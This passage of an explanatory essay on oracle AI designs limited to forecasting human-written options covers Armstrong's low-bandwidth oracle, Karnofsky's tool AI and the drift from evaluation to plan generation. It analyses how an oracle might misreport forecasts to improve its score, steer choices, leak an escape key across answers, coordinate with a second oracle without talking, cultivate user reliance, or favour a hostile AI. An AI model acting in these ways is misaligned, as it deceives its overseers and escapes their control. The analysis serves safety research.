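# Oracle AI That Only Evaluates Options Written by Humans

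## Oracles that only forecast what people propose

In the study of AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. People read its answers and decide whether to act on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong. Interest in oracles comes from a worry that AI systems more capable than people could be very useful but very hard to control. Confining such a system to answering questions looks like a way to keep much of its usefulness while blocking most of the ways it could do harm. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the proposal at length and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

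Part of the remaining danger depends on what people ask for. If a city asks an oracle how to prevent road deaths, the oracle answers with a plan, which the city may carry out without fully understanding it. An evaluate-only oracle has a further restriction meant to reduce this risk. People write the candidate actions, and the oracle forecasts what each would lead to but may not suggest any of its own.

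### One decision from start to finish

Suppose that 40 people died last year on the roads of a mid-sized city, and the council wants the number down. (The city and its figures are invented.) Its staff begin by writing options. An option is a candidate action or policy, set out in enough detail that someone could forecast its consequences. "Make the streets slower" fails that test, because the consequences depend on which streets, from when, and with what enforcement. After some drafting the staff have three:

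- The speed plan: a limit of 30 km/h on every residential street from March 2027, with signs but no new cameras.
- The junction plan: rebuild the twelve junctions with the worst records before the end of 2027.
- The patrol plan: double the number of night-time breath-test patrols from March 2027.

These three options are the menu, the full list that the council gives the oracle for this decision. The staff are the proposers and the oracle is the evaluator.

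Next the council has to choose what the oracle will forecast, and it settles on deaths within the city limits during 2028, as the police count them, in three bands: fewer than 20, 20 to 29, and 30 or more. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) formalizes this arrangement with a finite set of actions, a list of outcomes that do not overlap and that cover every possibility, and a probability for every outcome under every action. With three plans and three bands, the council's oracle has to give nine probabilities.

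A poorly chosen list of outcomes can spoil a decision even when every forecast is honest. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager who must keep an old software system or deploy a new one. The manager values four outcomes at 10 (exceeds target), 9 (meets target), 5 (minor failure) and 0 (major failure). The old system has probabilities of 5, 65, 25 and 5 per cent for these, and the new one 45, 30, 5 and 20 per cent. The old system's expected value is 7.6 and the new one's is 7.45, so the manager should keep the old one. Suppose the list instead merges the two good outcomes into "success" and the two bad ones into "failure", and the manager values these at their midpoints, 9.5 and 2.5. The old system's expected value is then 7.4 and the new one's is 7.75, so the manager would choose the new one. Every probability is still correct, but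 the manager can no longer see that the new system's failures are mostly major ones.

A council that counts only deaths runs the same risk with serious injuries. Hudson and colleagues would let the forecaster choose which outcomes to forecast, since it can identify which details matter. They prove that no scoring rule (a formula that rewards a forecaster by comparing its forecast with what happened) can reliably get a single forecaster to do this well, but that competition between two forecasters to change the decision can. This may well be an improvement, but it gives the machine some of the drafting that the evaluate-only design had assigned to people.

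Once the menu and the outcomes are settled, the oracle returns a conditional forecast for each option, a prediction of what will happen if the city adopts that option.

| | Fewer than 20 deaths | 20 to 29 deaths | 30 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed plan | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Junction plan | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Patrol plan | 5% | 45% | 50% |

In this report, "if the city adopts the speed plan" refers to the effect of adopting the plan, not to what its adoption would reveal about the city. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the difference with a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad, so its win is a sign of the bad economy rather than the cause.

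The "if" also deals with a known weakness of oracles. Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe someone who asks a question-answering system for next week's price of a stock. Traders who hear the answer act on it, and their trades may make the answer wrong, or make it come true when it otherwise would not have. A plain forecast of road deaths in 2028 has the same trouble, because a frightening number might push the council into action. As Hudson points out, forecasting separately for each possible response removes that loop, since the response is the route by which the forecast would have changed the outcome. (Drivers might still read the forecast in the newspaper and slow down.)

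People then choose among the plans. A council determined to stay below 30 deaths takes the speed plan, which gives it a 75 per cent chance, compared with 65 per cent for the junction plan and 50 per cent for the patrol plan. A council willing to gamble on a large drop takes the junction plan. The patrol plan looks worst, but it might still be the right choice if it costs a tenth as much as the others, which the table cannot show because nobody put cost on the outcome list. Economists who study paid experts often have the decision maker commit in advance to a rule for turning forecasts into a choice. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) sets out one such model. The evaluate-only design needs no such rule, so the council can argue about the table or turn down all three plans.

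### How good the forecasts would be today

This procedure doesn't require a superintelligence, and Alexander names three forecasting companies that already sell conditional forecasts as a feature. On ordinary, unconditional questions, AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In a more direct comparison, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

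When the Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that the best human forecasters were still ahead. Progress is hard to measure because if the city picks the speed plan, nobody finds out what the junction plan would have done. Researchers have got round this with Freeciv, a strategy game that they can save, change in one respect and replay. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which forecasts from Claude Opus 4.5, by now an old model, became sharply less accurate when the question included a real change to the game. Accuracy stayed near its usual level when the researchers substituted a condition that changed nothing, so the model's difficulty was with predicting the effects of the change rather than with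 the conditional wording.

*CivWorldBench* (2026), a larger benchmark on the same game, tested eleven language models in 475 simulated worlds. Most of them predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance but estimated its size poorly. The city's staff already knew when they wrote the three plans that all of them would probably reduce deaths. The council needs to know which plan would reduce deaths most, and that depends on the size of each effect. Nobody knows yet how far results from a game apply to a road network, but the nine numbers in the table still deserve less trust today than an AI's election forecast.

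### Predictions and problems

The case for limiting an oracle to this kind of work goes back to *Thinking inside the box*, which separates predictions ("what would happen if?") from problems ("how can we achieve this?"). Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom regard predictions as less risky because a person has already described the action and the oracle only fills in what follows. When the council poses a problem, the oracle searches through everything that could count as a solution, and a stated goal rarely excludes all the solutions that people would hate. For example, closing every road would bring road deaths close to zero. The council would see what was wrong with that plan, but it might not notice drawbacks in another plan that only an expert could find, or that no human expert could.

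The same paper notes that the two categories overlap, since someone can solve a problem by asking for enough predictions. Wording can also blur the line. The question "What would happen if the council hired the world's best road engineer and did whatever she advised?" asks for a prediction, but to answer it in any detail, an oracle has to work out what the engineer would advise, and so write the plan itself. Asking "what would happen if" therefore gives no protection unless the option spells out the action before the oracle sees it.

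### The safety case for human-written options

Supporters of the restriction can argue that people understand what they wrote, that the AI has less room to insert a harmful plan, and that people remain responsible for the choice.

One reason to have people write the options is that they understand what they write. The officer who drafted the junction plan needs a forecast of how many lives it will save, but she knows which streets will close and why each part of the plan is there. She might not understand a plan from a much more capable machine this well. Human authorship may not be the only way to get plans that people understand, though. In the "open agency" model of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposing, evaluating and acting are separate roles, as they are here, but AI models write the proposals. People and other AI systems then compare the plans, and a badly explained plan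 is a good candidate for rejection. If Drexler is right, how clearly a plan is written matters much more than who wrote it. Whether he is right depends on how well a reader can check a plan from a cleverer writer, and nobody has good evidence on this for systems far beyond human ability.

The claim about room for harm rests on counting the results the AI can bring about. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that an oracle would like to escape human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would let it. An oracle free to write anything will find that answer. One remedy is to shrink the set of possible answers until the dangerous ones are gone. An evaluate-only oracle does this in part, since it returns a table of numbers where an unrestricted one might return a fifty-page programme. Many answers remain, though, since three rows of three whole percentages,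 with each row adding up to 100, allow about 137 billion different tables. The protection comes from how the city uses the table. Whatever the oracle fills in, the council ends up with one of three plans that its own staff wrote, or with none, so a crooked forecast can do no more damage than the worst of those plans.

Restricting an oracle to options written by people is reassuring for road safety, but less so if a defence ministry writes the options and one of them is a first strike. People write terrible options quite often, and a dishonest oracle could do serious harm by rating just one of them favourably.

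Responsibility is a more familiar concern, and designers of decision aids for doctors have considered it without reference to superintelligence. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the machine supplies evidence for and against each hypothesis and the person decides which hypotheses to explore. The usual alternative is a machine that recommends an answer and then defends it. Miller's version is looser than an evaluate-only oracle, because it may also filter out unlikely options or generate new ones. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, argues that the approach suits medicine, law and critical infrastructure, where someone must answer for the decision and has time to think. It also concedes that weighing evidence takes more effort and that many people would rather have a recommendation.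 This weakens the claim about responsibility, because if the councillors routinely adopt whichever plan has the highest number in the left-hand column, the oracle in effect decides, even though they remain formally responsible.

### What could go wrong even if the rule holds

Even if the city follows the procedure faithfully, it might miss its best option, such as lighting its pedestrian crossings properly, because nobody on the staff thought of it. The oracle would have no way to suggest this option, even if it could have identified it. The size of this loss is partly an empirical question, and it surely varies between fields. It may be small where experts have explored the options for decades. In a new field, or one where the best options seem strange, people could lose most of the benefit a capable AI could provide.

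Evaluating options may also not stay separate from generating them once people start using the forecasts. The staff see that the speed plan scores 75 per cent, add cameras, ask again, drop the limit on two main roads, and ask again. They write every word, but after a few hundred rounds of redrafting, the oracle's replies have largely shaped the plan. The city then regains some of the options it was missing, and perhaps some of the risk that came with them.

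A forecaster can also steer a choice it does not make. Steering here means moving the decision maker towards an option through the content, selection or presentation of forecasts, and even refusing to answer might do it. False forecasts are the crudest method, and an oracle can have a reason to use them without wanting to escape or harm anyone. Hudson shows that a lone forecaster whose reward depends only on accuracy can gain by misreporting. The junction plan's results are hard to predict, so an honest forecast for it will tend to score badly if the council adopts it. An oracle that makes the plan look worse than it is can push the council towards a more predictable one and get a better score. The city then never rebuilds the junctions, so nobody can check the false forecast.

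## Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle that picks from a list

One way to remove the lone forecaster's incentive to misreport is to ask for no forecasts. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle, people write the list of permitted answers and the oracle can only pick from it. "Bandwidth" here means the amount of information an answer can carry. The council would submit its three plans, and the oracle would name one and earn a reward if that plan turned out well. This keeps half of the evaluate-only rule, since people still write every option, but the oracle makes the choice and nobody sees the forecasts behind it.

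Armstrong had already described the core of the idea as a "confirmed selective oracle". It was selective because it chose among answers fixed in advance, and confirmed because someone later told it how its answer had turned out. In his example, the oracle is shown 1,000 stocks and names the one it expects to rise most, and a year later a person types in that stock's rank. The machine's only aim is to make that number small, so nobody has to define truth or honesty for it. Armstrong considered this aim very unsafe in itself, because the machine could also pursue it by breaking out or manipulating people. He therefore wanted the oracle sealed off, with no clarifying questions and a full reset between uses. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) credits Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg with the older ideas of resetting an oracle after each question and restricting it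 to yes-or-no answers.

### A key that opens the box

The design again assumes that the oracle wants to escape and that some answer would let it. In an early version, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) imagines that answer as an argument that an arbitrarily intelligent oracle would use to persuade its user, Alice, to release it. Because persuasion is hard to model, he replaces the argument with a secret key of unknown length. An eavesdropper, Eve, hears everything Alice hears, and the oracle gets the maximum reward if Eve learns the key. Eve can also represent Alice herself after the argument has changed her mind.

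The substitution replaces a question about psychology with one about counting. Suppose the key has 20 binary digits, giving about a million possible keys, and Alice's list has 1,024 options. The oracle's choice of one option can carry 10 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. If the oracle ignored Alice's question and used its whole answer to convey information about the key, it could narrow Eve's search from about a million keys to about a thousand. Eve would still almost certainly guess wrong, and the oracle would have given up its reward for a good answer, so it does better by answering Alice's question.

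The same list would let the oracle escape if the key were 10 bits long. The list has to be far shorter than the number of possible keys, and Alice doesn't know that number. Armstrong accepts that the dangerous message could be very short, if the box has a flaw that a small signal can exploit, or very long, if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptics who each hold a veto. The model therefore gives Alice a reason to keep lists short, but she can't use it to work out a safe length.

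### Rewarding a good choice

The list settles what the oracle may answer, and the reward settles what counts as a good answer. For the stock question, Armstrong suggests

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is the company the oracle names, |L| is the number of companies on the list, and r(o) is the rank of the named company's stock at the end of the year, with 1 for the best. On a list of 1,000, the best stock earns the oracle 1, the worst earns 0, and the hundredth earns 900/999, or about 0.90. Someone who cares mainly about finding the winner could use 1/r(o) instead, which gives the hundredth stock only 0.01.

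The choice of formula can reverse the oracle's advice. If a safe company is certain to finish 50th, and a risky one has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first but otherwise finishes 500th, the first formula values the safe company at 0.95 and the risky one at 0.55. Under 1/r(o) their values are 0.02 and 0.10, so the oracle names the risky one.

Alice does not have to write the formula out, because a capable enough oracle could predict how she will score its answer. She can therefore ask for things she can recognise but not define. However, the oracle then optimises for the score she will later give, which might not match the quality of the answer.

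Stock prices are public, so ranking a thousand stocks costs almost nothing. A funder with a thousand research proposals would have to fund all of them to rank them the same way. Armstrong proposes funding the project the oracle names and one other drawn at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle if its choice performs better. The funder can use entirely subjective criteria to judge which project did better.

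Comparing the named project with a single random rival gives the oracle the same expected reward as a complete ranking would, and the funder pays for two projects instead of 1,000. Suppose the named project would have come r-th if the funder had paid for all 1,000. Of the 999 possible rivals, 1,000 − r are worse, so the named project wins with probability (1,000 − r)/999, which matches the stock formula.

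The comparison, like the formula, also favors dependable options. A project with a one-in-five chance of a great discovery, and nothing to show otherwise, beats a random rival only about a fifth of the time. A competent, unexciting project might win four times in five, so the oracle would pick it. A funder looking for breakthroughs would have to reward the size of the win.

The council could not easily use this method. If it rebuilt the junctions and doubled the patrols in the same city, both would affect the same death count, and nobody could tell which had worked better. Random comparison suits options that people can try side by side, such as research grants or treatments for different patients.

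### Answers that make themselves come true

Alice hears the answer before the outcome is known, so the answer can change the outcome. Armstrong calls a question top-answer-preserving if the best answer when the oracle stays silent is still the best answer when the oracle gives it. The answer may affect events, as long as it doesn't change which item on the list is best.

He built a small demonstration with 26 invented companies, lettered A to Z. Company A had an expected profit of 23, B of 22, C of 21, and so on. A simple neural network was given 14 companies chosen at random and learned to name the most profitable. In one version of the task, naming a company raised its profit by 10 if it was A, C, E or any second letter after that, and lowered it by 10 otherwise.

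Suppose B and C are the two strongest companies on the list. If the network gives no answer, B has the highest profit, at 22. If it names B, B's profit drops to 12, below C's 21. If it names C, C's profit rises to 31. C is the correct answer, but only because the network gives it. The network was less accurate in this version because it had a more complicated rule to learn. A reward for being right is enough to favour an answer that becomes true because it is given, even without deception or a wish to escape. If naming any company had instead added half a point to its profit, B would have remained the best answer and the question would have been top-answer-preserving.

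*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces the problem of predictions that affect their own outcomes to economists who proved in 1954 that a correct public prediction can exist even though people react to it. But several predictions may be correct in this sense, and a forecaster scored on accuracy can choose whichever it prefers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even an AI that is purely trying to predict correctly has this freedom. The 2026 paper proposes reporting a set of self-consistent answers, which shrinks to the usual single estimate when the prediction has no effect on events. To do this, an oracle limited to one name would have to give up the short answer that was supposed to make it safe.

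Research funding has a similar problem. If good scientists join whichever project the oracle names, that project will beat its randomly chosen rival partly because of the oracle's reputation, and the funder will be rewarding the oracle for that reputation.

### Several questions in a row

Limiting the information in each answer doesn't automatically limit the total across several answers. Two oracles that each pick from 32 options can convey up to 5 bits apiece, but together they can convey 10 bits, as much as one oracle picking from a list of 1,024 options.

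Armstrong illustrates this with a hundred doors, one of which hides a prize while the rest hide traps. The key is six bits long. A choice among a hundred doors can carry more than six bits, enough to reveal the key, so Alice splits the question between two oracles. One gives the first digit of the door number and the other gives the second, so each has at most ten possible answers. But she can't reward either oracle until she has both digits and opens a door. The first oracle can therefore pass on three bits of the key and leave the second to supply the other three. They can do this without communicating, because each can work out what the other would do.

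His fix is to finish one question before asking the next. Suppose Alice faces ten doors with ten more behind each, and there is a sign behind the correct first door. She asks the oracle which first door to take, goes through it, sees the sign and gives the oracle its full reward before asking about the second door. Because the first oracle's reward is settled before the second question, it gains nothing by leaking half a key for the second oracle to complete.

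That solution depends on the reward being episodic, which means that the oracle cares only about the reward for the current question. It also rules out redrafting a plan in response to one reply after another, because a council that asked about road deaths in 2028 would have to wait for the 2028 count before it could safely ask again.

If the oracle cares even slightly about later questions, near-ties are useful to it, because choosing between two almost equally good options lets it send a signal while barely worsening its answer. Armstrong recommends shorter lists and questions with a clear best answer that people can check later. The best answer may be clear to the oracle but not to Alice, so this advice needn't limit her to easy questions. It also means she can't tell beforehand which of her lists contain near-ties.

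Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, explains more precisely why short episodes help. In his model, an adviser earns approval in each round of a conversation. It can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant on it. In his worked example, the less helpful answer immediately reduces approval by 0.1 units. If the user starts with no reliance, that answer then adds 0.01 units in every later round, which the adviser discounts by 5 per cent for each round of delay. When the adviser gives the less helpful answer in the first round, the later gains total 0.097 units in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round one. An adviser that maximises approval therefore builds reliance in the 16-round session but never in the 15-round one.

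Oberman chose the numbers behind the threshold for illustration, but the mechanism is general. An oracle that answers only once per episode has no later round in which to benefit. Oberman also shows that inspecting answers one at a time is a poor substitute for a short episode, because an answer can deepen a person's reliance on the oracle while recommending exactly what they would have done anyway, and an inspector would see nothing wrong with it. Users keep their trust in the oracle when it is reset, so Alice may stop checking after twenty excellent stock picks even if no oracle tried to win her trust.

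### One name or a table of forecasts

The evaluate-only oracle gives the council much more information than an oracle that picks from a list. Naming one of three plans carries about 1.6 bits, while the table of nine whole percentages carries about 37. Rounding every figure to the nearest ten would reduce the table to about 18 bits, still eleven times as much as a name. With 1,000 research projects and three outcomes for each, a name carries 10 bits and a full table about 12,000, enough to encode some 1,500 characters of text. The difference matters a great deal if the danger lies in what an oracle might convey to a person or another machine.

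On the other hand, the table lets people choose for themselves. An oracle that returned only a name would have chosen between the safer speed plan and the riskier junction plan based on the attitude to risk built into its reward, and the councillors might never have learned that there was a decision to make. They also couldn't have seen how far ahead the winner was, or whether all three plans were so poor that they should write a fourth.

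For a city whose oracle has roughly human ability, the table seems well worth the extra bits, because the oracle is unlikely to persuade anyone to do anything drastic with nine percentages. Giving only the name makes more sense for the machine in Armstrong's model, whose abilities have no known upper limit.

### The 2019 contest

Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes to find out what people could do with such limited answers. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) invited questions for the low-bandwidth oracle and for a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

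Many entrants had trouble with the list. One proposed asking which direction of AI safety work was best and which global risk people were neglecting, with answers of up to 100 words. Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth oracle couldn't answer these questions because it needs a list of answers to choose from. Another entrant wanted an ordered list of the questions people ought to ask, and got a similar reply. During the contest, Armstrong added a rule that entrants must state how long each episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome. Shortly before the deadline, Armstrong (2019) warned in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* that some entrants had clearly misunderstood the designs, and that every question needed an automated way to check the answer.

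People tend to turn to an oracle when they don't know what the possible answers are, but this one requires them to list those answers first.

The better contest entries supplied a list in two ways. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) names Wei Dai and William_S as joint winners of the low-bandwidth prize. William_S proposed that people list possible lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle picks one and people draw another at random. They then think about both for a fixed time and judge which was more useful. This repeats the research-funding method, and it still relies on someone having written down the important criticism.

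Wei Dai suggested building the list from combinations instead of writing each option by hand. To find serious crimes in progress, his oracle would choose a pair of coordinates on Earth and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. To find software bugs, it would choose a location in a program and one of a few types of error. Such a list can contain an answer that nobody had thought of, but it can also be enormous. Dividing the Earth's land into squares a hundred metres across would give about 15 billion squares, so the coordinates alone would bring the answer to 34 bits. The method works when the question is where to look, but nobody has a comparable grid of all possible road-safety policies.

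Checking the answers was no easier, and both winning entries depended on people to search or to judge, despite the request for automation. One entrant, who wanted the oracle to pick the passage most worth studying from a set of technical proposals, admitted that the reward would favour apparent insight over real insight. Armstrong answered that this would remain a problem until someone could measure real insight.

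One entry tried to get the benefits of a full ranking while showing people very little of it. The oracle ranks a million experiments, and a simple program draws three of them at random. People carry out those three without knowing how the oracle ranked them, and independent experts judge how much was learned from each. After the judging, the program reveals the oracle's order for the three and, in random order, the names of its top ten experiments, then deletes everything else. The full ranking could carry about 18 million bits, and people see about 180. That is nine times as much as a single name from the same list would carry, but the experimenters can't favour the experiments the oracle ranked higher, because they don't know the ranking when they carry them out.

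The entry closest to an evaluate-only oracle was Wei Dai's "Consequentialist". People write a list of actions, the oracle is meant to pick the one with the best consequences, people carry it out, and judges later score the results. Another participant, cousin_it, described in the contest's discussion how this could fail. A hostile AI might be about to appear when one action on the list would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle its maximum reward after winning, the oracle will recommend a different action. The recommendation could therefore do harm even if every action on the list looks harmless.

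A short list does not protect against this, because choosing between two actions takes only one bit. With a long list, reviewers may miss a disastrous flaw in one of the proposals. If they miss one in a thousand, a random draw will pick that proposal once in a thousand times, but an oracle that stands to gain from the disaster will pick it every time. Short episodes help somewhat, because the oracle gains only if the disaster benefits it before the judges give their score. If a policy's effects take ten years to appear, the judges must wait ten years or score it before they know how it turned out.

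## Karnofsky's planning tool and whether evaluation turns into generation

Armstrong's oracle chooses from a list written by humans. In an earlier proposal, the machine goes through the possible actions and reports one, and people decide whether to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out this idea in 2011 while arguing by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype.

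The emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) show the design changing within a week. On 13 May Karnofsky described a program of two lines. Someone gives it data and one hypothetical action, and it forecasts what would happen and prints the forecast. That is an evaluate-only oracle, because the action has to come from somewhere else. By 18 May he had a planner, which he compared to Google Maps. The user now supplies only a goal, and the program works as follows:

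1. Work out from the user's request how to score outcomes.
2. Take an action from the set of all possible actions and forecast its outcome.
3. Score the outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. When no actions are left, show the user the best one, with forecasts for its parts.

Karnofsky thought that only the forecasting needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

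A year later he criticised the Singularity Institute, a group working on AI safety, for neglecting this kind of machine. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces that part of his critique, distinguishes tools from agents. Both calculate which action would be best, but a tool then displays the calculation, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence involves two separate steps, considering possible actions and scoring each one. If so, a programmer could write both steps and leave out any instruction to act.

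Karnofsky wanted the separation to keep the machine from acting. The evaluate-only design separates the process one step earlier, between considering actions and scoring them, so it relies on his guess more heavily than he did.

### The search inside the loop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, answered that the second step hides most of the difficulty. No machine can check every possible action. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) points out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route between two towns. A designer would use a search method that estimates the remaining distance and skips most routes, and the faster methods of this kind don't guarantee the shortest route.

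His better example is the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of turns will do. But with 18 possible turns at each step, there are about 10^25 sequences of 20 turns, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 400 million years to check them all. It took researchers about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. They could always predict the result of a sequence perfectly, but they lacked a good way to decide which sequences to look at.

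A planner's answer therefore depends on its goal and on which actions its search easily finds. Two planners with the same goal and equally good forecasts could report quite different plans.

Yudkowsky counted four parts of Karnofsky's tool that nobody had explained how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that searches for plans, and one that explains the result. When people write the options, the oracle doesn't need the first or third. The councillors weigh deaths against cost themselves, so the oracle doesn't have to understand their goals, and their staff search for plans. With three plans on the menu, the planner's loop runs three times. If the last step then shows every forecast instead of the best action, the planner reduces to Karnofsky's two-line program.

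The search is no easier, though. The council's answer now depends on which plans its staff easily think of, and they consider far fewer plans than a machine would.

Having humans write the menu also resolves part of an ambiguity that a reader of Karnofsky's critique noticed, which is whether the tool forecasts what will happen if people carry out an action or what will happen if the computer reports that action. For a planner, the two forecasts can differ because people may botch a reported plan or react to it in some other way. An evaluate-only oracle reports no actions, so the council can ask only for the effect of adopting the plan. But people still react to its forecasts. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone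 at no cost. Having humans write the plans doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because it comes from the report.

When Karnofsky asked which part of his planner worried Tallinn, Tallinn named the forecasting function, and that is the part that remains.

### Choosing the best of a long list

Anyone can turn an evaluator into a generator by feeding it candidates and keeping the best. In reply to the two-line program, Tallinn argued that a trivial "master" program could query the oracle repeatedly and pick whichever action did best on some measurable goal. His example was a program that searches for whatever data, sent over the internet, would most reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension was probably trivial, but he doubted that a program able only to send data could achieve as much as a well-funded person.

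The power of this method depends on how many options there are and how good they tend to be. In a simple model, each option's quality is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve), so the typical option scores zero and quality is measured in standard deviations. The model also assumes that the oracle forecasts perfectly, so it always identifies the best option on the list.

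The expected quality of that option has no simple formula, but it is easy to compute. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.54 for a list of ten. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 for a hundred and 6.45 for ten billion. For a thousand it is 3.24, and a simulation in SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) gave about 3.2.

Suppose the plans the city's staff might write would prevent an average of 4 road deaths a year, with a standard deviation of 2.

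| Options on the menu | Expected quality of the best | Lives it saves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.5 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 16.9 |

Longer menus help, but with diminishing returns. Going from one option to ten saves about three more lives a year, going from ten to a hundred saves about two more, and going from a hundred to a thousand saves another one and a half. A council with three plans should clearly ask for seven more, but it might reasonably decide that writing a thousand is not worth the trouble.

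The model overstates the value of long lists in two ways. Staff in the same office tend to have the same ideas, and ten variations on a speed camera are worth much less than ten independent draws. Real forecasts also contain errors, and a longer list makes it more likely that the top score goes to an option the oracle has overrated. But the bell curve may understate the value of a long list in fields where a few options are vastly better than the rest. If each standard deviation multiplied an option's value by ten, an option 1.54 standard deviations above average would be worth about 35 times the typical one, and an option 3.24 above would be worth about 1,700 times as much. Scientific research may fit this pattern better than road safety does.

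Blind listing does much worse when a good plan needs many details to be right at once. If an excellent plan depends on getting 20 yes-or-no design choices right, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a thousand plans drawn at random have about one chance in a thousand of including the right one. With 40 such choices, the chance is about one in a billion. The oracle would recognise the excellent plan immediately if asked about it, but the list would almost certainly not include it.

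### From judging plans to finding them

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation between the forum writer Raemon and the researcher John Wentworth, applies this to requests such as a plan to cure cancer. In Wentworth's view, most possible plans fail, and most that would work involve gaining power and resources in ways that are bad for people. Someone who checked each plan carefully would have to read an enormous number to find one that was both effective and harmless, whereas people imagine that if they asked an oracle for a hundred plans, perhaps half would be reasonable. He thinks the danger comes from searching for powerful plans, so it would exist even if the machine only printed a list.

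Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument has the same structure for any task, and that it clearly fails when the task is beating a grandmaster at chess. He guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and asked what makes curing cancer different.

Wentworth's argument is much weaker when people write the options. The council's staff start with plans that resemble those of other cities, rather than drawing at random from all possible plans, and few of the plans they start with involve seizing power.

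Forum readers also argued over how much the rarity of good plans matters to someone who can recognise them. One held that it matters little, because finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection if one in a hundred is good and 33 bits if one in ten billion is, which is more but not obviously a different kind of problem. A researcher could train a neural network to imitate a person's judgments of plans, then train a second system to produce plans that the first one rates highly.

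A sceptic asked how this would work if judging a single plan takes ten hours of thought. Judging a hundred million plans would then take more than 100,000 years, and perhaps only one of them would be good. The first writer answered that judges can do more than say yes or no. In one experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly saying which of two attempts looked more like one. The robot would probably never have learned if they had waited for a perfect backflip before giving any feedback. The sceptic accepted that comparisons help but thought that many problems would still be hard to solve, such as building a self-driving car that never crashes, even though it is easy to tell when one has crashed. Cryptography relies on functions whose outputs anyone can check but nobody can work backwards from.

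Both sides have a point, but the optimist's case mostly holds for an evaluate-only oracle. The sceptic's best objection was the ten hours required, and an oracle might need only seconds. Its forecasts are also graded, so small improvements to a plan show up as small changes in the probability. For example, a plan with a 75 per cent chance of keeping deaths below 30 beats one with a 65 per cent chance.

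If each correct choice in the plan with 20 design choices improves the forecast on its own, the staff can start with any version, change one choice at a time and keep every change that helps. They reach the best of the million combinations after 21 forecasts. If the choices only work together, the forecast won't change until all of them are right, and the staff do no better than someone listing plans blindly. Most policies probably lie somewhere in between, which is why legislators who redraft a bill after seeing its estimated cost can often reduce it.

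So a single forecast evaluates a plan without generating one, but a long series of forecasts does both. After 21 forecasts, the oracle's answers have selected the final plan from about a million. A short, fixed menu limits the damage from a dishonest oracle to the worst plan on it. That protection is weaker when 20 choices are open to revision, because the oracle can steer the staff to any of the million combinations by misreporting some forecasts by a percentage point, and nobody has looked at most of those combinations as a whole.

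The obvious precaution is to fix the list of options before the first forecast arrives, or to allow only one round of revision, but the council would then give up the easiest improvements. A less restrictive rule would let the staff redraft freely but require someone who has not seen the forecasts to review the final plan from scratch. This works only if the reviewer can understand the plan, which is likely if it contains 20 familiar choices and much less likely if it contains 2,000.

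None of this stops a person from writing Tallinn's master program. The oracle can't easily distinguish a person's questions from a program's, so its operators would have to limit who can ask and how often. Karnofsky expected the greater danger to come from someone using such a machine to take control of the world, and these limits do little to stop the machine's owner.

### Plans that slip out in a single answer

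A search through many candidates is easy to notice, but the staff can also get a plan out of the oracle with one innocent question.

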